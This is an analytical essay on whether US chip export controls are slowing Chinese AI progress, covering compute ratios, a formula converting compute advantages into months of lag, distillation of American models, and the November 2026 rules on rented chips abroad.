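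Investment may be a more important source of money for chips than revenue from users. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026 and about 100 billion in October, or roughly $22 billion in total, according to OhmyNews. The largest share will reportedly go toward a data center with about a gigawatt of power. Investors may have cared more about the quality of DeepSeek's models than about how many people use them, but a lab with little revenue can still raise money for chips.

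Deployment is therefore the better measure of which economy benefits more from AI, or whose technology other countries rely on, but it is a poor measure of which country will first build a model with dangerous new abilities. Qian's argument is convincing on that last question.

### How scarce chips limit service

A lab can have an excellent model but too few chips to serve everyone who wants it. On November 16, 2026, DeepSeek limited the length of free users' conversations and their daily use of its chatbot so that it could devote more computing to paying customers. OhmyNews attributes the limits to a shortage of chips and data centers. Weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter had quadrupled in two months, to 59.2 trillion tokens.

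The shift from chatbots to agents makes such shortages worse. At ChinaTalk's rate, a lab with 50,000 H100e for inference can process 960 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 960 million casual users at 1,000 tokens each, but only about 1.7 million tasks like the 20-step example above, or several times that many if the lab saves the results of earlier reading. A lab can therefore run out of chips without gaining any users if its existing customers start giving it longer tasks.

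A lab short of chips can limit use, raise its prices, offer a smaller model or let the model think for less time. A smaller model or less thinking gives users worse answers than the lab's benchmark scores suggest. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in its longest thinking mode, which is expensive to offer to millions of people. Two labs with equally good models can therefore provide quite different services.

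Releasing a model's weights partly makes up for a lack of chips, because other companies then run the model on their own. The developer gives up much of the revenue, but open weights may help explain why Chinese models can be so widely used abroad despite China's chip shortage. More efficient models also reduce the need for chips. If Qwen4-Max does a task with half the tokens, Alibaba can serve about twice as many customers with the same chips.

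American companies are short of computing power too. Amazon expects to have too little to meet customer demand in 2026 and 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Usage limits at a Chinese lab therefore don't by themselves show that export controls are working.

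## Converting a compute advantage into months

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, although the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that American labs have about 16 times as much compute. These figures are easier to reconcile if we express the compute advantage in months too. OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled every year since the end of 2023, so a lab growing at that rate would have had a sixteenth of its present compute 24 months ago. Better methods shorten the lag further, because a follower can now do more with each chip than the leader could then.

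### A simple formula

Suppose a model's ability depends only on its developer's *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. A new method that gives the same results with a third of the compute triples effective compute. Suppose also that both countries use the same methods at any given time. Then if the US has *R* times as much compute as China, it also has *R* times as much effective compute.

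If American effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the US was at China's present level *L* years ago, where *g*<sup>*L*</sup> = *R*. Taking logarithms and converting to months gives

lag in months = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes published estimates that efficiency improves three- to fourfold a year. Multiplied by fourfold annual growth in compute, that makes *g* about 12 to 16. The lags in the table are calculated rather than measured, using a *g* of 15, and of 5 for much slower progress.

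| Compute ratio (*R*) | Lag if *g* = 5 | Lag if *g* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 8 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 16 | 21 months | 12 months |

When *g* is 15, doubling the compute ratio adds only three months to the lag, whether the ratio goes from 4 to 8 or from 8 to 16.

Like the published lags, the formula measures how long ago the United States was at China's current level, so it uses only the American growth rate. How long China will need to reach today's American level depends on its own growth. With a ratio of 16, American growth of 15-fold a year and Chinese growth of eightfold, China would be 12 months behind but would need 16 months to reach that level.

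The efficiency estimate is the weakest input. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that the published figures agree only by coincidence, since some describe the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls, which is the rate that matters to a follower. Its author expects this compute requirement to fall 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

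If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency 20-fold, *g* is 80 and a 16-fold compute advantage equals a lead of only 7.6 months, close to the observed lag. MIRI's range gives a lead of 5 to 16 months. Distillation could still be important, because it is one of the reasons that reaching an old level of ability takes less compute over time.

Sharing methods may not benefit both countries equally. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few methods that work better at larger scales. A lab with more compute would gain more from these methods, so the lag would be longer than the formula gives.

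### The Institute for Progress estimate

According to ChinaTalk, IFP compares the compute of the top American labs with that of Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad, and gets a ratio of about 16 to 1. This measures something different from the ratio of about 15 to 1 for chips owned, though the numbers are similar. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, IFP estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

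The formula also gives 13 months if *g* is about 13, as it would be if compute grew fourfold and efficiency a little over threefold a year. It also accounts for 80,000 Hours likening the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Halving the lag is equivalent to taking the square root of the compute ratio, which reduces it from 16 to 4.

IFP's two steps leave a lag of 6.5 months, almost exactly what analysts observe. This match is good evidence for the estimate only if IFP worked out the effect of distillation from the experiments, without adjusting it to fit the observed lag.

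*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier IFP report, puts the US compute advantage at about 10 to 1 and the lead in models at about eight months. It cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add another seven months. The earlier report would then put China 15 months behind without distillation, two months more than IFP's later analysis, even though its compute ratio is smaller. Getting 15 months from a ratio of 10 requires a *g* of only about 6 in the formula, so the two estimates imply very different rates of progress.

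Fist and colleagues also say that tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100:1, adding "several months" to the lead. With a *g* of 13, raising the advantage from 10:1 to 100:1 would add almost 11 months. That fits their best case, in which the US lead grows to more than two years.

Other estimates that distillation halves the lag may not be independent. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan as saying the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan also co-wrote IFP's August report.

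### What China gains by following

Distillation is only one form of fast-following. Chinese labs can also learn from published research, from researchers who change jobs, or from seeing that something is possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team with few technical details built a similar system within seven months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the team's system scored 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half the compute. Several labs likewise released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

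A company that follows the leaders also saves money on ideas that don't work. But MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that they can't avoid most of this cost.

Chinese labs can also save money on shared training environments, which are sets of tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, with an automatic check of whether the model has succeeded. American labs pay a premium for the newest ones, which suppliers often sell to others months later for much less. In ChinaTalk's example, a Chinese lab that waits gets the same training for a tenth of the price and can spend the difference on something else.

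Theft of model weights could have the largest effect on the lag. Fist and colleagues say that well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it. If a Chinese lab obtained an American model's weights, its lag behind that model would end immediately.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any fast-following. This is essentially the observed lag of seven months plus IFP's 6.5 months for distillation, so it isn't a separate measurement. ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because that figure covers only distillation.

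The author also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American labs hold back their best models. That would make the lag about nine months. If compute alone should produce a 13-month lag, fast-following would then shorten that lag by only four months, not 6.5.

A more basic problem is that the formula assumes both countries have the same methods at the same time, which already includes some fast-following. Suppose efficiency triples every year and Chinese labs get each American method a year late. With a *g* of 15, this delay adds about five months, so the lag from a 16-fold compute advantage would be 17 months instead of 12. If IFP's model makes the same assumption, its 13-month estimate applies to a China that can't distill American models but can still learn from American research. A China that had to discover everything itself would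 probably be further behind.

American labs also learn from Chinese ones. They can study DeepSeek's published methods and hire researchers from anywhere. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods helps labs with little compute much more than it helps labs with a lot of it. Distillation, however, helps the follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

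### How much distillation helps

If Anthropic's figures are right, Chinese companies have collected American models' outputs on a large scale. According to Senate testimony by Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million by Alibaba.

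If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained about 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax's, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 trillion tokens. That is almost 400 times the roughly 4 billion DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. Some of the tokens would be repeats, since coding agents reread the same files many times.

Chinese officials and companies dispute how much distillation matters and whether it is illegitimate more than they dispute that it happens. The Chinese government rejected the American claims as "unfounded accusations" and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times. In July, Chinese regulators told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Several leading Chinese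 labs deny that distillation is the main reason for their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes the American campaign as an attempt to protect American interests in the AI market.

The Reuters article in the Straits Times draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. They show Chinese companies and universities using American models to produce training data for Alibaba's Qwen and other systems. This is good evidence, independent of Anthropic, that this practice, known as distillation, is widespread. But the documents mostly concern smaller models for practical uses, so they don't show how many months distillation saves at the frontier.

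Experiments show large benefits on some tasks and small ones on others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning written by three American models. The table shows the percentage of problems it then solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
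| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The reasoning added about 50 percentage points on the easier problems but only 1 to 5 on the harder ones. The untrained model scored almost zero on school mathematics, which suggests that it may not have been giving answers in the expected form. If so, part of the gain came from learning the format.

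DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show a similar difference between subjects. R1 scored 97.3 percent on MATH and 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 86 percent of R1's MATH score but less than half of its GPQA score, while one with 32 billion parameters kept 87 percent of the GPQA score.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. With a *g* of 13, a fourfold saving equals 6.5 months and a hundredfold saving almost 22, so an estimate in months depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch guesses that the saving for broad abilities is severalfold, which agrees with IFP's estimate, but both rely partly on the R1 experiments.

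The results for different model sizes also mean that we can't simply add the contributions of chips and distillation. A lab needs enough compute to train and run a large model before it can get most of the benefit of distilling a stronger one. Fist and colleagues therefore argue that chip controls also limit what labs gain from distillation.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that people overestimate the benefits of training on other models' outputs. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that does this itself. Beren says that such data mostly gives a model a start before reinforcement learning, and that the big gains come afterwards, when the model practices on its own attempts. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason this way without any examples from another model, though less efficiently. Beren adds that Chinese labs could pay Chinese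 experts to write examples, as American labs already do with their own experts.

This is a convincing argument that Chinese progress wouldn't stop without distillation, but a less convincing one that the lag would hardly change. Beren says a lab can replace the missing examples by having its model make many attempts and keeping the best, but concedes that this uses compute inefficiently, and Chinese labs are short of compute. Using human experts is also slower and much more expensive than querying Claude.

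According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, saying that distillation could help it close the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to surpass them. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, according to Hindustan Times. This suggests that distillation matters even to a company with plenty of money and chips, although we can't estimate from one company's experience how many months it is worth.

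Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that big technology companies need distillation less than startups do because they can train on data from their other businesses. It pointed out that Anthropic hadn't accused any of them of distillation. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of collecting more data for distillation than the other four firms in its September report combined.

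### Other explanations for the short lag

Even if compute alone should produce a lag of 13 months, fast-following may not explain all of the difference between that and the shorter lag observed. Chinese labs might also make better use of their compute. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, and DeepSeek has invented several methods that save compute. Anthropic lists talent, along with distillation and loopholes in the chip controls, as a reason Chinese models are so close.

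However, Chinese methods would have to be about four times as efficient as American ones to account for the whole difference. Epoch AI thinks labs with more compute are more likely to have better methods, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. American labs can also adopt any method that a Chinese lab publishes, so a Chinese advantage of this size would probably not last long.

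Miscounted compute is a more serious possibility. The table shows how much of a seven-month lag would remain unexplained at different compute ratios, using the formula with a *g* of 13.

| Compute ratio | What it counts | Lag from compute | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Labs' compute, in IFP's later analysis | 13.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 10 | US and Chinese compute, in IFP's August report | 10.8 months | 3.8 months |
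| 8 | National compute, with rented chips counted for neither country | 9.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 5 | National compute, with rented chips counted for China | 7.5 months | 0.5 months |

The lowest ratio leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. But the ratio between leading labs is more relevant, and it could be well above 5 to 1 if China's compute is more thinly spread than America's. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes the opposite, that China will pool almost all its compute by 2027 while the US pools very little, but calls this assumption conservative because it makes the American lead look smaller.

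A lab can also get much more compute than its usual share for a single training run. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and used data taken from American labs, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If so, K3's short lag was partly due to chips that an estimate of Moonshot's compute could easily have missed.

Comparisons of individual models are too uncertain to settle the question. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a ratio of about 16. But Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to almost 500, even if the K2 Thinking estimate were exact.

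Benchmark tuning could also make the observed lag shorter than the true one. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially likely to do well on the tests they were trained for and worse elsewhere. If the true lag were nine months instead of seven, it would be four months shorter than a 16-fold compute advantage implies, and less than two months shorter than a tenfold advantage implies.

IFP's estimate that distillation closes half the gap is therefore plausible, but near the top of the range these figures support. The evidence fits a contribution from distillation of two to six months better than a single number. The lower end assumes a compute ratio of about 8- to 10-fold and some benchmark tuning, while the upper end requires IFP's 16-fold ratio and an observed lag of no more than seven months.

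New defenses may soon narrow this range. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers now recover its models' hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. If distillation shortens the lag by six months and these defenses hold, the lag should grow considerably as Chinese labs release models trained without fresh American data. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its defenses, and labs can still see a coding agent's code and actions. The limits on renting chips abroad also took effect in November, so if the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to separate their effect from that of the defenses.

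## Judging whether chip denial is working

Denial is working if China has less of what the US wanted to withhold than it would have had without the controls. Nobody can observe a China without the controls, so every verdict depends on a guess about it. Chinese compute and models have improved enormously since October 2022, but they would have improved without the controls too, so comparing China before and after that date doesn't show whether denial is working.

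### What to compare

Whether chip denial is working depends partly on its goal, and US officials have named several. BIS said in 2023 that its rules concerned chips critical for military advantage. The stated goal of the December 2024 rules was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for AI, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. When the rule on rented chips came out in November 2026, John Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect America's lead in the AI race. The controls could achieve one goal and miss another, for example by cutting China's compute while distillation kept its models just as close to America's.

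The verdict also depends on what the controls are compared with. Suppose Chinese firms would have had 6 million H100e with no controls, and 1 million under controls that nobody could evade. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million would then be less than half of what they would have had without controls, but almost three times what they would have had under perfectly enforced ones. Supporters of the controls could accurately cite the first comparison, and critics the second.

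The Institute for Progress (IFP) has come closest to estimating the free-market case. It calculated that if the US had sold B30As to China, the American advantage in new compute would have been 4 to 1 or less in 2026. The actual advantage that year was probably between 8 and 12 to 1. If each ratio held long enough for the two countries' total compute stocks to match it, the formula for converting compute into months (with effective compute growing 13-fold a year) would give a lag of 6.5 months with the sales and 10 to 12 months without them. Withholding that one chip would then add three to five months to the lag, or about half that if distillation halves the lag. The measured lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, so an effect of this size would be easy to miss.

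The controls also kept changing, from limits that let Nvidia sell H800s to case-by-case licenses for H200s. The H200 rule in the Federal Register also requires that chips for China take no factory capacity from American buyers. Four years of data therefore cover several policies, all of which did little about rented chips until November 2026.

### A verdict for each measure

| Measure | Latest value | Trend since 2022 | Suggests | Strongest reason for doubt |
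|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | US has 8.6 times as much (end of 2025) | China's stock is growing, but its world share was probably steady or slightly lower in 2026 | Success | Counting H20s by their value for inference cuts the ratio to about 5 |
| Accessible compute | US has 5.1 times as much (end of 2025) | Chinese firms rent more abroad | Partial success | The true ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 9 |
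| Annual supply | US adds 8 to 12 times as much (2026) | Huawei's output is growing, but Nvidia's is growing faster | Success | Smuggling is uncertain, and past forecasts of Huawei's output were too low |
| Training compute | OpenAI's final runs in 2024 used about 30 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Unclear, because American labs disclose little | Weak success | Compares several American runs with one Chinese run |
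| Time lag | Six to seven months (late 2026) | Has averaged about seven months since 2023 | Either | Distillation shortens it by an unknown amount |
| Score gap | About 3 percent (Bloomberg Intelligence, September 2026) | Down from 10 to 15 percent a year earlier | Failure | Percentages shrink as scores approach 100, and other indexes show a wider gap |
| Use in China | More than 700 million users (June 2026) | Up by about 100 million in six months | Failure | Counts people who used AI once in six months |
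| Use abroad | Chinese models lead on OpenRouter (October 2026) | Ahead for 26 weeks | Failure | A small sample, and open-weight models can run on chips outside China |
| Revenue | Six Chinese companies earn a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclear | Weak success | Chinese companies charge much lower prices |
| Military capability | No public measure | Unknown | Nothing | Any effect would be mostly secret |

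Chip denial looks successful on the measures closest to the chips and mostly unsuccessful on those further away. We would expect this pattern if the controls reduced China's compute and Chinese companies then found ways to do more with what they had. We would also expect it if the controls did little and China had less money to spend on chips, so the ratios alone can't prove success.

The gap in scores between American and Chinese models is the best evidence that chip denial is failing. However, the Artificial Analysis index showed the American lead growing in late 2026, although the index was revised in the meantime.

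A steady time lag is consistent with chip controls working and with them failing. Critics can say that four years of controls haven't lengthened the lag, while supporters can say that it would have shrunk without them, because China has many talented researchers and can copy American methods. Critics can add that the lead once looked far longer. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put it at three years or more in 2022, and that it seemed to have shrunk to weeks by July 2026. But "weeks" was an impression from the days after Kimi K3's release, when K3 was more than five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the 2022 figure was an expert guess, so the lead has probably shrunk less than these numbers suggest.

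Nobody outside government can measure how the chip controls affect China's military. A drone or a code-breaking system might need far fewer chips than a chatbot that serves millions of people. If so, the controls could greatly reduce China's total compute without weakening its armed forces much.

### What supporters and critics argue

Moolenaar thinks the controls are sound and the problem is leaks. He welcomed the November rule as a sign that the US is serious about "closing dangerous export control loopholes". In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the rule long overdue but says its success will depend entirely on enforcement.

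Malaysia provides the best evidence that enforcement can work. After the US threatened to restrict chip shipments to the country, Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes, which these figures wouldn't cover.

The best reply to Moolenaar is that supporters of the controls can always blame leaks when Chinese models keep up, citing H800s, then smuggling, then rented chips. A government that can't stop the leaks at a reasonable cost should judge its policy with the leaks included. This is a good argument against crediting the controls with what they would achieve if everyone obeyed them, but a weaker one against closing a particular leak, since the Malaysian permits seem to have achieved a lot.

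Other analysts expect the controls to work slowly. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) argued that China could still train and run frontier models, but at a much higher cost. They expected this to put China at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI for at least the rest of the decade. Fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips reportedly worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, and developers complained that Huawei's software was unstable. They examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90 percent had been trained on Western hardware.

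Stockpiles explain much of the delay. The H800s and H20s that Chinese companies bought legally still work. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began, and Huawei was still using up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. A rule may therefore have little effect for years, until a stockpile runs out.

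If this is right, shortages should appear in deployment before they appear in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run needed only about 0.3 percent of China's installed stock for two months, but serving a model takes more chips as users increase and tasks get longer. The limits DeepSeek put on free users in November fit this pattern.

The weakness of this view is that its supporters can always say the effect will come later. Blablová and Rahman name a period, so their prediction can be proved wrong. A chip shortage in China doesn't prove that denial is working, since American companies were also short of chips in 2026. If the effect takes too long, Chinese chipmakers may catch up first.

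Jensen Huang argues that China already has enough compute. He says it could make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many "because energy's free", according to ChinaTalk.

But China is short of chips, whatever it pays for energy. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, and the average Huawei chip that year will have 0.6 times the computing power of an H100. To match Nvidia, Huawei would have to make about 38 million chips, 25 times as many as Epoch AI expects.

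Chinese companies also behave as if they are short of chips. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to run AI, although people normally use these cards for gaming and design.

Huang is right to the extent that China has enough compute to train a model close to the best American ones, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown. That doesn't mean it has enough to run as many experiments as OpenAI or to serve agents to hundreds of millions of people. Huang also has an interest in the question, since he wants to sell China more chips.

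The last objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and 50 percent by May 2025, according to Blablová and Rahman. The November rule gave Chinese companies another reason to switch to domestic chips. On November 19 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that domestic chips would support all of its training. The next day MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, told employees that the company would adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would backfire on the US, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

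But American sales would probably not have ended China's push for self-sufficiency. China's 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weak point five years before the controls, and when the US offered H200s in 2026, the Chinese government let few of them in.

The type of control also matters. Withholding chips gives Huawei more customers, while withholding chipmaking machines and memory limits how many chips it can make. For now the limits on production matter more, because SMIC can't meet existing demand. Even before the November rule, 80,000 Hours expected American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. The extra customers could matter more in the 2030s, since they give Huawei money and help it find faults in its software.

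### The rental curbs of November 2026

The new rule on rented chips should be a better test than the earlier rules, because it cuts off a large source of compute in a few months. Rented chips make up about 23 percent of China's compute in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027, according to IFP figures quoted by the investment bank Natixis in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025 works out to 37 percent. About two thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. Natixis links 32 percent of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China. That share would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

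The license threshold is low. In Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, an analyst at the rating agency S&P equates it to about one megawatt of power and says it therefore covers most data centers. This agrees with the threshold of about 760 H100s, which would need 1.1 megawatts at 1,450 watts each. National Law Review explains that a data center that installed its chips before the rule also needs permission if it later starts selling Chinese companies more than the threshold amount.

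If the rule took away every chip that Chinese companies rent and they replaced none, their compute would fall by 23 to 37 percent. By the formula above, that would add only one to two months to the national lag. The loss would be far worse for a company that trains mostly abroad, as Moonshot seems to.

Moonshot prefers to rent computing capacity from overseas providers, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published in The Business Times on November 26. If it loses all of this capacity, Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more. A person familiar with its operations thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, an eighth the value of Tencent's Japanese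 contract.

Longer gaps between releases would raise Moonshot's average lag. Kimi K3 was 5.3 months behind on the ECI when it came out. If each new model were equally far behind at release, Moonshot would be 8.3 months behind on average with a release every six months, and 11.3 months behind with one every twelve. These averages exclude smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The national lag would grow less because other Chinese labs would release models in the meantime.

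The reported delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence about the effect of chip restrictions than some coverage suggests. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American defenses against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites Reuters but attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it can hardly have caused Z.ai to miss a November release.

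A delayed model doesn't always mean that a lab has fallen behind. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 may not set Z.ai back much.

Bloomberg found signs of spare capacity in the region. Ronit Jain, the head of the startup Liquid Compute, said in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* that data centers that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell their computing to American ones. The rule encourages this because it exempts qualifying US-headquartered companies from the new licenses for Southeast Asia and Brazil, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Operators also need to find customers quickly. Natixis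 cites a calculation that a B200 cluster financed mostly by debt must be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs.

The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. But Jain says prices had already begun to fall in October, before BIS released the rule, and they were still 58 percent higher than a year earlier. He also runs a business building an exchange for this kind of computing. The price is therefore weak evidence about the rule's effect, although his account of operators looking for new customers is plausible.

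The rule's effect is harder to date because companies had started adapting before it arrived. Reuters reported on November 12 that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity. Earlier that month, Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

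Chinese companies can also still use data centers in the US. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, though suppliers there need licenses above the same threshold. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* cites analysts who say the government rushed the rule and left drafting errors in it.

### Why the distillation defenses spoil the test

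Anthropic and OpenAI began acting more aggressively against distillation in September, two months before the rental rule. Chinese developers told The Information that American models now give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model. One researcher thought the models also use slightly unusual words, which leave a statistical fingerprint in any model trained on their answers.

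These defenses could matter more than the chips. SBS reports an estimate from inside DeepSeek that the gap, now three to six months, would grow to nine months if American labs blocked distillation completely. That would add three to six months, while the formula implies that losing every rented chip would add one or two. If Chinese models are nine months behind in late 2027, the defenses alone could explain the gap.

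A lab that can't collect answers from American models needs more compute, because its model has to learn from its own attempts instead. Cutting off the lab's rented chips at the same time makes that compute harder to get, so the two measures together could delay the lab by more than the sum of their separate delays.

Comparing labs would help separate the effect of lost chips from that of defenses against distillation. ByteDance uses large clusters abroad, but its founder reportedly banned distillation of other companies' models. If ByteDance slows down in 2027, lost chips are the more likely cause. A slowdown at a lab that distills but trains on chips in China would suggest that the defenses are the cause. It isn't clear whether DeepSeek is such a lab. It is moving to Huawei's chips, but Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says it developed its latest model on Blackwells, according to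 Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The location of those Blackwells is unclear.

Moonshot is the least informative case because it depends on both rented chips and distillation. Reuters reports that it has also begun to distill Google's and Meta's models, so the defenses at Anthropic and OpenAI may hurt it less than they seem to. China also has too few leading labs for comparisons between them to prove much.

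### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

The first useful data will come after mid-February 2027, when existing suppliers must have licenses. Training, post-training and testing then take months, so models developed with fewer rented chips should start to appear in the second half of the year. A twelve-month average of the lag will be more reliable than a single day's measurement.

| When | What to measure | Would count for denial | Would count against denial |
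|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2027 | Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | They fall well below a fifth of China's compute, and Chinese chips don't replace them | Chinese firms keep the capacity through licenses, or replace it in the US |
| During 2027 | Usage limits at Chinese and American labs | Chinese labs restrict their customers much more | Both restrict them about equally |
| Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Average time lag | It rises to nine months or more, including at labs that don't distill | It stays near seven months although China's compute has fallen |
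| 2028 | Huawei's output of compute | It stays near the 1 percent of Nvidia's that Epoch AI projects | It reaches 10 percent or more |

A steady lag of seven months would rule out a large effect on models, but not an effect of a month or two, which is about the size of the measurement error. Supporters would also have to show that China's compute fell. If Chinese companies moved their rentals elsewhere, a steady lag would be evidence of how well the US enforced the rule, not of how much chips matter.

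Huawei's output in 2028 will test the December 2024 controls on memory and chipmaking machines. Low output would be stronger evidence for those controls than for the limits on selling chips, since it would mean that Huawei had gained customers it couldn't supply.

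## Deciding how large a lead would be enough

If the lag grows to nine months in 2027, supporters of denial will have better evidence that it works. The US government would still have to decide whether nine months is enough or whether to tighten controls to lengthen the lead. To decide, it needs a purpose for the lead, a measure that fits that purpose, and a level at which it would stop trying to widen the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks people who want a large lead which capabilities it should cover, how large it should be and how long it should last.

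| Purpose | Measure that fits it | Possible stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down for safety without falling behind | Months between finished models of equal ability | The lead exceeds the planned delay plus a margin for error |
| Repair weaknesses before a dangerous ability spreads | Months from defenders' first access until a rival has an equal model | Defenders have repaired the most important systems |
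| Do more work with AI, in the economy or the armed forces | Accessible compute | The US can run a chosen multiple of what China can |
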